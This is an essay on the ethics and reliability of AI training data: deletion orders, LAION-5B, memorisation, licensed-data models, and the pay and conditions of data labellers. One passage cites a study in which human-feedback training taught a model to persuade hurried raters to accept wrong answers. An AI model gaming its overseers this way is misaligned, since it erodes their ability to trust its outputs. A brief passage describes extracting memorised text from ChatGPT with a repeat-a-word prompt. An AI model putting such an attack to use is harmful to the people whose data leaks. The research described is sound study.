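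In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-management app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

The third case, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, came in December 2023. The company had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, without telling customers. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

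| Case | Material used without consent | What the company had to destroy | Did the complaint allege that the product worked badly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Users' photos | Photos, face data, models and algorithms | No |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's personal data | Data and algorithms | No |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images of shoppers | Images and algorithms | Yes |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, settled 2025 | Pirated books | The pirated files | No |

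The Rite Aid case is the only one in which the way the company obtained its data helps explain the errors. Many pictures came from security cameras or employees' phones and were too poor for reliable matching. Shoppers who don't know they are being photographed can't choose to face the camera in good light, as someone who had agreed could. This is one of the few ways that a lack of consent leads directly to bad data. Kurbo may have had a similar problem, since children could sign up by claiming to be older. Any algorithm trained on those records would have learned from false ages.

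The argument for deletion is mainly about fairness and deterrence. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum should "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. If a company must delete the photos but may keep the algorithm, it keeps most of what it gained. Chopra complained that the FTC had let earlier violators keep their algorithms, although a 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already required their deletion. Deletion became more useful to the FTC in April 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use one of its main legal powers to recover money.

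Deletion is a weak deterrent if it is the only penalty. Suppose a company expects to make $10 million from an improperly trained model and has a 20% chance of being caught. If getting caught means losing only that gain, the company still comes out $8 million ahead on average.

Critics object that deleting a model can be disproportionate to the wrong. If 0.1% of a model's training photos were used improperly, destroying the model also destroys what it learned from the other 99.9%. A company can cheaply retrain a small face-recognition system without those photos, but the cost of retraining a leading language model could ruin all but the richest developers. The legal scholar Tiffany Li warned in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022) that deletion orders could fall hardest on small companies. Customers who did nothing wrong also lose a product. Deletion may not even remove what the model learned,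 because other models may have learned it by training on its outputs.

Researchers have looked for ways to make a model "unlearn" particular material without retraining it from scratch. So far, these methods often suppress the material instead of removing it, and a little further training can bring it back. A regulator that accepts unlearning in place of deletion would need to test whether the material can be recovered.

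The difference between the FTC's orders and the Anthropic settlement partly reflects the law. The FTC treated the algorithms as products of the violation, while Alsup had held that training was lawful. American copyright law allows courts to order infringing copies destroyed, and The New York Times asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed when it sued in 2023. That request is stronger if a model counts as a copy of the works. In November 2025 a London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, but a week later a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies.

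### What unexamined collection lets in

In 2022 a German non-profit published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to online images with their captions, for training image generators. Nobody asked the photographers or the people pictured for consent, and the list was too long for anyone to check every image. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about a third of them.

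That is about one link in 1.8 million. A reviewer who looked at 10,000 random images would have had roughly a 0.6% chance of finding one. Thiel used the dataset's own safety scores to pick out likely cases, then compared their digital fingerprints with databases of known images. Child-protection groups already maintained those databases, so LAION could have arranged a similar check before publishing the dataset.

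The images harmed the children in them whether or not any model learned from the images. Thiel thought they probably had some influence on the models, but that a model could also produce such material by combining what it had learned from legal pornography with ordinary pictures of children. Removing the illegal images is necessary but would not be enough to make a generator safe. Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on parts of the dataset, unless they had added safeguards.

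LAION withdrew the LAION-5B dataset and in August 2024 published a version with 2,236 links to suspected illegal material removed. The new version is less likely to contain such material, but the photographers behind the remaining billions of images still haven't consented to their use. Consent and inspection are separate safeguards, since a developer could inspect material it had no permission to use, or license an archive without checking what was in it. Both are often missing because a developer can collect data in bulk without doing either.

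### Models that repeat their training data

Models can also repeat personal details from their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, including some names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later a team including several of the same researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. They did this mainly by asking it to repeat a single word forever, until it stopped repeating the word and began to output memorised text.

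Image generators reproduce their training data less often. Another group led by Carlini took 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each. Among the 175 million results, they found near-copies of only about 100 training images, some of them photographs of identifiable people.

A model is most likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data, whether or not the author consented. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. It had memorised far less of most other books they tested. A licence from J. K. Rowling would have made the copying lawful, but the model would have been just as likely to reproduce the book.

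Asking for consent can still help prevent leaks of personal data. People who are asked can refuse or leave out their phone number, and a developer that has to ask must first find out whose data it holds. It can then remove duplicates and contact details. It can also automatically compare the model's answers with the training text to find leaks. Outsiders without the training data have to guess which prompts will produce a leak and then find the original text elsewhere, so their tests are much more likely to miss one.

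### Products that disappear

Users may lose access to a model that works perfectly if its developer had no right to the data. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Ross Intelligence stopped operating in early 2021, blaming the cost of the Westlaw lawsuit. Its customers lost their search tool while the company's liability was still undecided, more than five years before the appeal court ruled.

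This risk depends on the developer's finances as well as its conduct. Anthropic could afford $1.5 billion and kept its models on sale, while a start-up facing a much smaller claim might have closed. A hospital or law firm choosing a supplier can reasonably ask about pending lawsuits and whether it could switch to another model quickly, because testing the model's answers would not reveal this risk.

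### Models trained on openly licensed text

If training on material taken without permission makes models worse, models trained only on permitted text should be better. In June 2025 Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. The researchers used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

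Comma performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of similar size, which had trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text. It did well on tests of academic knowledge and programming but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because people seldom put an open licence on casual writing about daily life. It was far behind the best models of its size in 2025. One of them, Qwen3 8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, had trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Comma run, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of licensing.

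For a more controlled comparison, the team also trained small models of the same design on equal amounts of text from different collections. Models trained on the Common Pile did better on most tests than those trained on the Pile, an older collection that included the pirated books of Books3. They did worse overall than models trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web pages gathered without permission. How carefully the text was selected seems to have mattered more than its legal status. However, a developer limited to openly licensed text would not have enough to train a model at the scale of the leading ones.

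Apertus, a Swiss project, took a less strict approach. In September 2025 two universities and the national supercomputing centre released models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where the pages had been collected before the opt-out, and filtered out some personal data. They also used a training method that skips a fraction of the tokens when scoring the model's predictions, which makes it harder for the model to memorise and recite long passages, whether or not the text is licensed.

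None of these projects shows that permission alone makes a model safer. A licence gives permission to copy a text but does not certify its contents. Books old enough to be in the public domain often contain racist language, and the team behind Common Corpus, another open collection, had to build a special filter for historical texts. Anyone can also put an open licence on a poisoned document. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes upload work under a licence they had no right to give.

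An open licence may also fall short of consent. In 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had assembled nearly a million photographs from Flickr for face recognition research. The photographers had chosen licences that allowed reuse, but most of the people in the pictures did not know they were being used this way. Somebody who answered programming questions under an open licence in 2010 also gave legal permission for reuse, but did not imagine a machine that might replace them.

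A model trained only on licensed data can still rely on another model that was trained on unlicensed data. CommonCanvas, an image generator from 2023, trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, and human judges rated its pictures about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2. But most of the photographs lacked useful captions, so the researchers used another model to write them, and that model had trained partly on LAION's images. A buyer who objects to unlicensed data has to decide whether to object to this indirect use as well.

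### The Dachau hypothermia data

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to use sound results obtained by terrible means, such as the torture and murder of prisoners. The comparison here concerns only the structure of that argument, because copying books or photographs without permission is far less serious.

In 1942 and 1943, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp forced about 300 prisoners into tanks of ice water, often until they lost consciousness, to study how to revive German airmen who had come down in cold seas. Between 80 and 90 of the prisoners died. An American investigator, Leo Alexander, at first judged the results reliable, and dozens of later medical papers cited them. Other researchers could not ethically repeat the experiments, and some believed the figures on cooling and rewarming could save lives.

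Robert Berger, a surgeon and Holocaust survivor, examined the surviving records in *Nazi Science* (1990), in the New England Journal of Medicine. He found that the main report left out basic facts such as the prisoners' ages and state of nutrition, gave inconsistent accounts of how quickly people cooled and at what temperature they died, and showed signs of fabrication. The chief experimenter, Sigmund Rascher, had a record of lying to advance his career. Berger concluded that the data were scientifically worthless, so the ethical dilemma about using them was largely an illusion.

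Rascher's work raises both of the reasons for distrust that this history has otherwise treated separately. His cruelty did not by itself make his thermometer readings wrong, but a man who answered only to his patrons and was willing to kill for advancement was also likely to invent results. Because nobody could run the experiments again, the only way to judge the figures was to study who had produced them and how. Anyone with access to an AI model, by contrast, can put new questions to it, so doubts about its origin can be checked against fresh evidence.

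Berger's answer doesn't help when the results are sound, as with the anatomical atlas that Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi, produced in Vienna. His institute received the bodies of more than a thousand people executed under the regime, and some of them probably appear in the drawings. Surgeons still regard the atlas as exceptionally accurate, and some have used it to find nerves during difficult operations.

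People who would permit such use argue that refusing it does not help the dead and may harm a living patient. They usually add conditions. Kristine Moe proposed in 1984 that scientists cite Nazi data only when the data are valid and no alternative will serve, and that they condemn how the doctors obtained them. In 2017 Rabbi Joseph Polak similarly concluded that surgeons may use the Pernkopf atlas if they tell people where it came from.

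Opponents reply that citing the data treats a crime as a contribution to science. They add that it may lead later researchers to think useful results will excuse them, and that it uses the victims again for a purpose they never accepted. In 1988 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency barred Nazi data on the poison gas phosgene from a report after some of the agency's scientists protested. Arnold Relman, who edited the New England Journal of Medicine, said he would not publish the Dachau results.

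### When a customer shares in the wrong

The worry about complicity is different for a commercial product. A doctor who cites Rascher, who died in 1945, pays him nothing, but a chatbot subscriber pays the company that took the data and may help convince the industry that it is cheaper to take material first and settle later. On this one point the objection has more force against an AI model than against the Dachau data, although the wrong is incomparably smaller. It has less force against a model that users download for free, though they can still help the developer by making its product popular.

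Redress also matters, and most victims of a copyright violation are alive and can accept payment. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the books on the Anthropic settlement list by April 2026, and the 350 valid withdrawals covered 0.4% of them. This suggests that many owners found the terms tolerable, but it doesn't show that they would have agreed beforehand. Suing alone is expensive, so a writer who takes $1,500 may have no better option. The settlement didn't offer this payment to owners of unregistered books.

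Anthropic argued in court that bargaining with each owner would cost more than the books were worth to it, so a duty to ask might have prevented such models. Alsup thought the evidence could support either side. Even if Anthropic was right, the cost of bargaining does not explain why it took books from pirate sites when it could have bought copies, as it later did for millions of other books. An objector could therefore accept training without permission and still refuse to reward the piracy.

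Payment often does not address people's objections to the use of their photographs. In 2022 an artist who uses the name Lapine found pictures of her face in the LAION-5B dataset that a doctor had taken for her medical file. She had consented to their use only for her treatment. Neither a $3,000 payment nor good behaviour by a model would resolve her complaint.

Customers can act on such objections only if they know what a developer used. Under the European Commission's template for training-data summaries, published in July 2025, developers must list the main public datasets they used and state whether they licensed private ones and whether they used customers' data or text from other models. For material collected from the web, larger developers must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. They must also describe how they respected requests not to use a work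 and how they removed illegal content. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A summary could reveal that a developer relied on LAION-5B or a known pirate site. But it doesn't have to list individual works, so Lapine could not use it to find her photographs, nor could most authors use it to find their books.

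## The working conditions of people who label training data

Unlike the novelists whose books were in Anthropic's pirated library, people who label training data agree to help build a model and are paid for it. But many describe the work as badly paid, rushed or distressing. A customer who hears this may expect a worse model, or may not want to benefit from such work. Experiments can at least partly settle whether these conditions make models worse.

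### How a labeller's judgement reaches a model

Data workers categorise, label, test and moderate the text, images, audio and video that developers use to train AI systems (Yang, 2026). For a language model, some workers mark passages as violent or harmless, and the developer uses these labels to train a classifier, a program that filters out violent text. Others write sample answers for the model to imitate. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or score a finished version of the model so that the developer can decide whether to release it.

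The comparisons usually train a preference model, which gives each answer a score r. In the standard method, the developer assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. If raters choose A 75% of the time, A ends up about 1.1 points ahead. If one rater in five clicks at random, A's share falls to 70% and its lead to about 0.85. This kind of carelessness weakens the lesson without reversing it. But if most raters make the same mistake, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the preference model will reward that mistake however many raters the developer hires.

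In a 2023 article republished by the AI Now Institute, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni called targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the quality of models at the time. Developers now also rely on automatic checks and evaluations by other models, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a new model's behaviour still depends on human raters.

### The Nairobi workers who labelled text for OpenAI

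In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to help make ChatGPT less toxic. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco company that promised digital jobs to young people from poor neighbourhoods. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could recognise violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, so from late 2021 about 36 people in Nairobi read and labelled examples. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail, according to *To make an AI chat bot behave*, PC Gamer's summary of TIME's findings.

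TIME found that the labellers earned less than $2 an hour. The lowest paid took home $1.32 to $1.44 after tax, depending on seniority and performance, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

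Sama and its workers disagreed about the workload too. Workers told TIME they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each. Some passages were over 1,000 words long, so the difference matters for the accuracy of the labels as well as the workers' health.

All four workers whom TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions. They said the counselling was unhelpful and hard to attend because of their work targets. Sama replied that employees could see licensed therapists individually or in groups. OpenAI said it took its contractors' mental health seriously and had understood that workers could refuse disturbing tasks without penalty. Some of the workers later petitioned the Kenyan government for an investigation. One of them, Mophat Okinyi,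 said the counsellors did not understand how this work affects people, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Even careful labellers sometimes needed guidance. One asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character's consent was unclear, but the document TIME saw contained no answer.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after it had collected images for a separate OpenAI project, some of which were illegal. OpenAI said it had never intended Sama to collect the illegal ones. Vota (2026) reports in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs.

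Pay that seems shockingly low in California can be a good wage in Nairobi. Vota describes a trial in which the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomised 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's training course. Those who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more a month than the comparison group, while those who got only the training saw no gain after two and a half years. Pay at Sama's centre was about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. But the trial did not examine the OpenAI project, and a higher income doesn't settle whether anyone should have to read accounts of abuse all day with inadequate support.

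### Google's raters and the 15-minute timer

The people who rate Google's AI answers are better off by most measures. Many are well-educated Americans, hired through contractors such as GlobalLogic at about $16 an hour or more in 2025. Google doesn't publish how many there are, but The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate of up to 12,000. Their complaints relate more directly to the quality of the ratings.

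*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) recounts what ten raters told the Guardian in September 2025. They said they worked in isolation under ever tighter deadlines and felt they were putting out an unsafe product. One said that after six months her time limit for each task shrank from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, which leaves 13 for checking them, and that may be enough for a simple subject. Another rater had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and the task haunted her because she was no expert on the subject.

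TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic's raters had been free to skip questions that called for expertise they lacked, until new guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. According to Android Authority, Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work.

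If Google is right, a mistaken rating doesn't teach the model anything false, but it can still do harm, because a company that compares two versions using unreliable ratings may release the worse one. In the earlier formula, bad training labels raise p, the chance that a model has a defect, while bad test ratings lower d, the chance of catching it. Ten interviews can't show how often either kind of error occurs, and nobody has published an error rate for these ratings.

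### What courts, unions and companies had changed by late 2026

Most of the lawsuits in Kenya concern a different Sama contract, under which workers decided which posts to remove from Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, accuses Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, of human trafficking, union busting and inadequate mental health support. His case was one of three against Meta still under way in March 2026, according to Nothias. Kenya's Court of Appeal had ruled in 2024 that Meta could face trial there, although the company never formally employed the moderators. In another case, brought by 184 former moderators, the court postponed its ruling again in February 2026, according to Tech-ish. A psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 144 of the moderators in that case. They were suing at the time and there was no comparison group, but so many diagnoses still count as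 evidence of harm.

A further 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million), according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni). They may find it hard to collect anything from Sama. In April 2026 the company announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November it was liquidating its assets and blaming the lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). The outcome of the cases may therefore depend on whether Meta is legally responsible for a contractor's staff.

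Workers have also organised. Moderators and labellers from Sama helped found the African Content Moderators Union in 2023 (Mathenge, *Data Workers Organizing*). *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenya's Data Labelers Association as fighting back against underpaid work. In September 2026, a French union and two Kenyan groups served formal notice on Teleperformance, a large French outsourcing company, over conditions at its Kenyan subsidiary (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for data workers and tighter rules for the whole outsourcing industry (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

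In the United States, GlobalLogic's raters published a letter in April 2025 demanding fairer pay and more job security. That September, WIRED reported that the company had dismissed more than 200 of the contractors working on Google's AI.

Much labelling now happens on online platforms, where people work from home. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that workers on one platform, Outlier, in Portugal, the United States and Germany estimated that they earned between $4 and $7 an hour once they counted unpaid time. These are individual estimates, but all are below the local minimum wage. An EU directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, presumes that such workers are employees if the platform controls what they do. It may help labellers in Portugal, but it won't help those outside the EU, such as workers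 in Nairobi.

### Pay, time limits and the accuracy of labels

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the effect of pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks. They offered workers different amounts, up to ten cents a set, to put traffic-camera pictures in chronological order. Better-paid workers sorted more sets but were no more accurate. The result was the same for word puzzles. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't make them try harder.

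Extra pay can improve work on tasks where effort makes a difference. In 2015 Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that a bonus for good work improved people's proofreading, as long as the bonus was large enough to notice. Bonuses did not improve results on tasks such as reading handwriting, where spending longer doesn't help much.

The evidence on time limits is also mixed. In 2016, Eddy Maddalena and colleagues asked workers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search, a task close to what Google's raters have done for years. Limiting the workers' time did not make their judgements worse, and they agreed with experts most when they had only 25 to 30 seconds.

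In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to harder questions were correct. Reinforcement learning based on human approval made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted its wrong answers to reading questions 24 percentage points more often than before, and its faulty programs 18 points more often. The study did not compare time limits, so more time might not have helped. But it shows that a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of hurried judges, which makes any later test that relies on similar judges unreliable.

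Poor instructions can mislead even diligent workers. Mihir Parmar and colleagues found that workers who wrote questions for language tests tended to copy patterns from the examples in their instructions. Models trained on such questions then got inflated scores, because the test questions followed the same patterns.

Generous pay doesn't guarantee good labels. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions from 2025, offered experts up to $5,000 per question. FutureHouse, a research organisation, later estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The exam's reviewers did not have to check a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

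Poorly paid workers can also produce good labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk labelled the pictures in ImageNet, the collection behind many advances in image recognition. A 2018 study put median earnings on Mechanical Turk at about $2 an hour. Researchers later estimated that about 6% of the labels in one widely used part of ImageNet were wrong. Naming an animal is much easier than checking a claim about chemistry, and several people voted on each picture. If each of three labellers is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

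Bad conditions therefore seem to matter most when they prevent people from doing what a task requires. A higher wage won't help a rater who lacks the medical knowledge to judge an answer, but permission to skip the question would. But these studies mostly measured short tasks and did not follow workers through months of disturbing material. Distress may well make people less accurate, but the experiments on pay and deadlines can't show by how much.

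### Human labels that a model wrote

Workers paid by the task have a reason to let a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that they had used language models for 33–46% of the 46 summaries. To get this figure, the researchers trained a classifier on older summaries by people and new ones by ChatGPT. They also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labelled all five as human-written, which suggests that it rarely mistook human writing for a model's. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

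Low pay doesn't explain this result. The workers earned $1 for about four minutes' work, or $15 an hour, about twice the US federal minimum wage. The experiment didn't vary the pay, so it can't show whether a lower rate would have led to more use of models. Nobody had told the workers not to use a model, so using one may not have been cheating.

In a second study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to discourage crowd workers from using language models to summarize text. They randomly assigned 720 people on the research platform Prolific to nine versions of the task. The estimated rate of use was 27.6% with no restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked people not to use a model and showed the text as an image, which was harder to copy. A vaguer request for summaries "in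 your own words" had little effect.

The summaries that models had apparently written were in some ways better than those people wrote. They kept 40% of the key terms from the original, compared with 31%. They were also much more alike. They might help a developer who wants accurate summaries, but a developer who collects them to learn what people think is no longer measuring that.

The main problem for provenance is that the record becomes false. Researchers caught 31 people through near-certain signs, such as pasted pieces of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using a language model. A bill of materials for AI would list the resulting dataset as human work, and a developer would not know that another model had written part of it, or which one. The experiments on subliminal learning make this a reason for concern even if every label looks fine. These estimates date from the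 summer of 2023, and both the models and people's habits have changed a great deal since.

### Whether a look at the labels makes people trust a system

Some researchers want developers to show users how people labelled the training data. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested how this affects trust. They showed 430 people a website for a system that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. Half saw a sample of training pictures with every label right, and the other half saw a sample with 50% of the labels wrong, including some smiling faces labelled "sad".

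Participants next saw either no results, four correct results, or results that were right for both white faces and wrong for both Black faces. They then answered questions about their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. No real AI was involved. The table shows their trust in the system's competence, which Chen and Sundar call cognitive trust.

| How credible participants found the training data | No results shown | All results correct | Wrong for Black faces |
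|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 4.9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| High | 5.6 | 5.8 | 3.7 |

Good labels raised this kind of trust a lot when people had no other evidence, somewhat less when they had also seen the system work, and hardly at all when they had seen it fail. A sensible assessor would combine the two kinds of evidence in roughly this way.

Other kinds of trust were less sensible. Participants who found the training data credible felt warmer towards the system and were more willing to follow its advice, even after seeing it get every Black face wrong. Chen and Sundar worry that this could lead people to rely too much on a faulty system. They suggest participants may have treated the two errors as isolated because they saw only four results. A company could exploit the effect by displaying its best labels, and users would struggle to notice what it had left out. Chen and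 Sundar cite an earlier study in which people couldn't tell racially unbalanced training data from balanced data.

In the experiment, people who labelled a few faces themselves found the data no more credible than people who watched a crowd worker do it. The website described the labellers as volunteers and did not mention their working conditions, so the experiment did not test how users would react to learning that a labeller had earned $1.32 an hour.

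### How much of the objection accurate labels would answer

If an audit found that every label from Nairobi was correct, the objection to how Sama and OpenAI treated the workers would be almost as strong. TIME's case against the companies never depended on the filter working badly, and sparing millions of users from disturbing text does not make up for what the workers had to read. But if an audit found Google's ratings accurate, the complaint about unqualified people judging medical answers would lose most of its force, though the complaints about pay and job security would remain.

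Most of the objection to Sama's work for OpenAI is moral, while a good part of the objection to Google's rating system is about reliability. A buyer worried about wrong answers would learn more by asking how much time raters had, what they knew about the subject, whether they could skip a question and who answered their queries than by asking what they were paid. Mistakes might also go unnoticed when jobs are insecure, because people who fear dismissal may not report that their instructions make no sense, but this is a guess about their behaviour.

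Reducing the wrong would have cost little. Even if all 36 workers had taken home $2 an hour for 22 nine-hour shifts a month, doubling their pay would have cost about $14,000 a month before tax. Limits on exposure and better counselling would have cost more, but hardly enough to prevent OpenAI from building its filter.

Customers who object to these conditions still have to consider how refusing to use a system would affect the workers. When OpenAI's contract ended, most of the labellers moved to worse-paid work, and when Meta's ended, more than a thousand people faced redundancy at once. Asking a developer to improve conditions may help workers more than asking it to end the contract. But a promise of decent pay would need outside audits, like those for fair-trade coffee.
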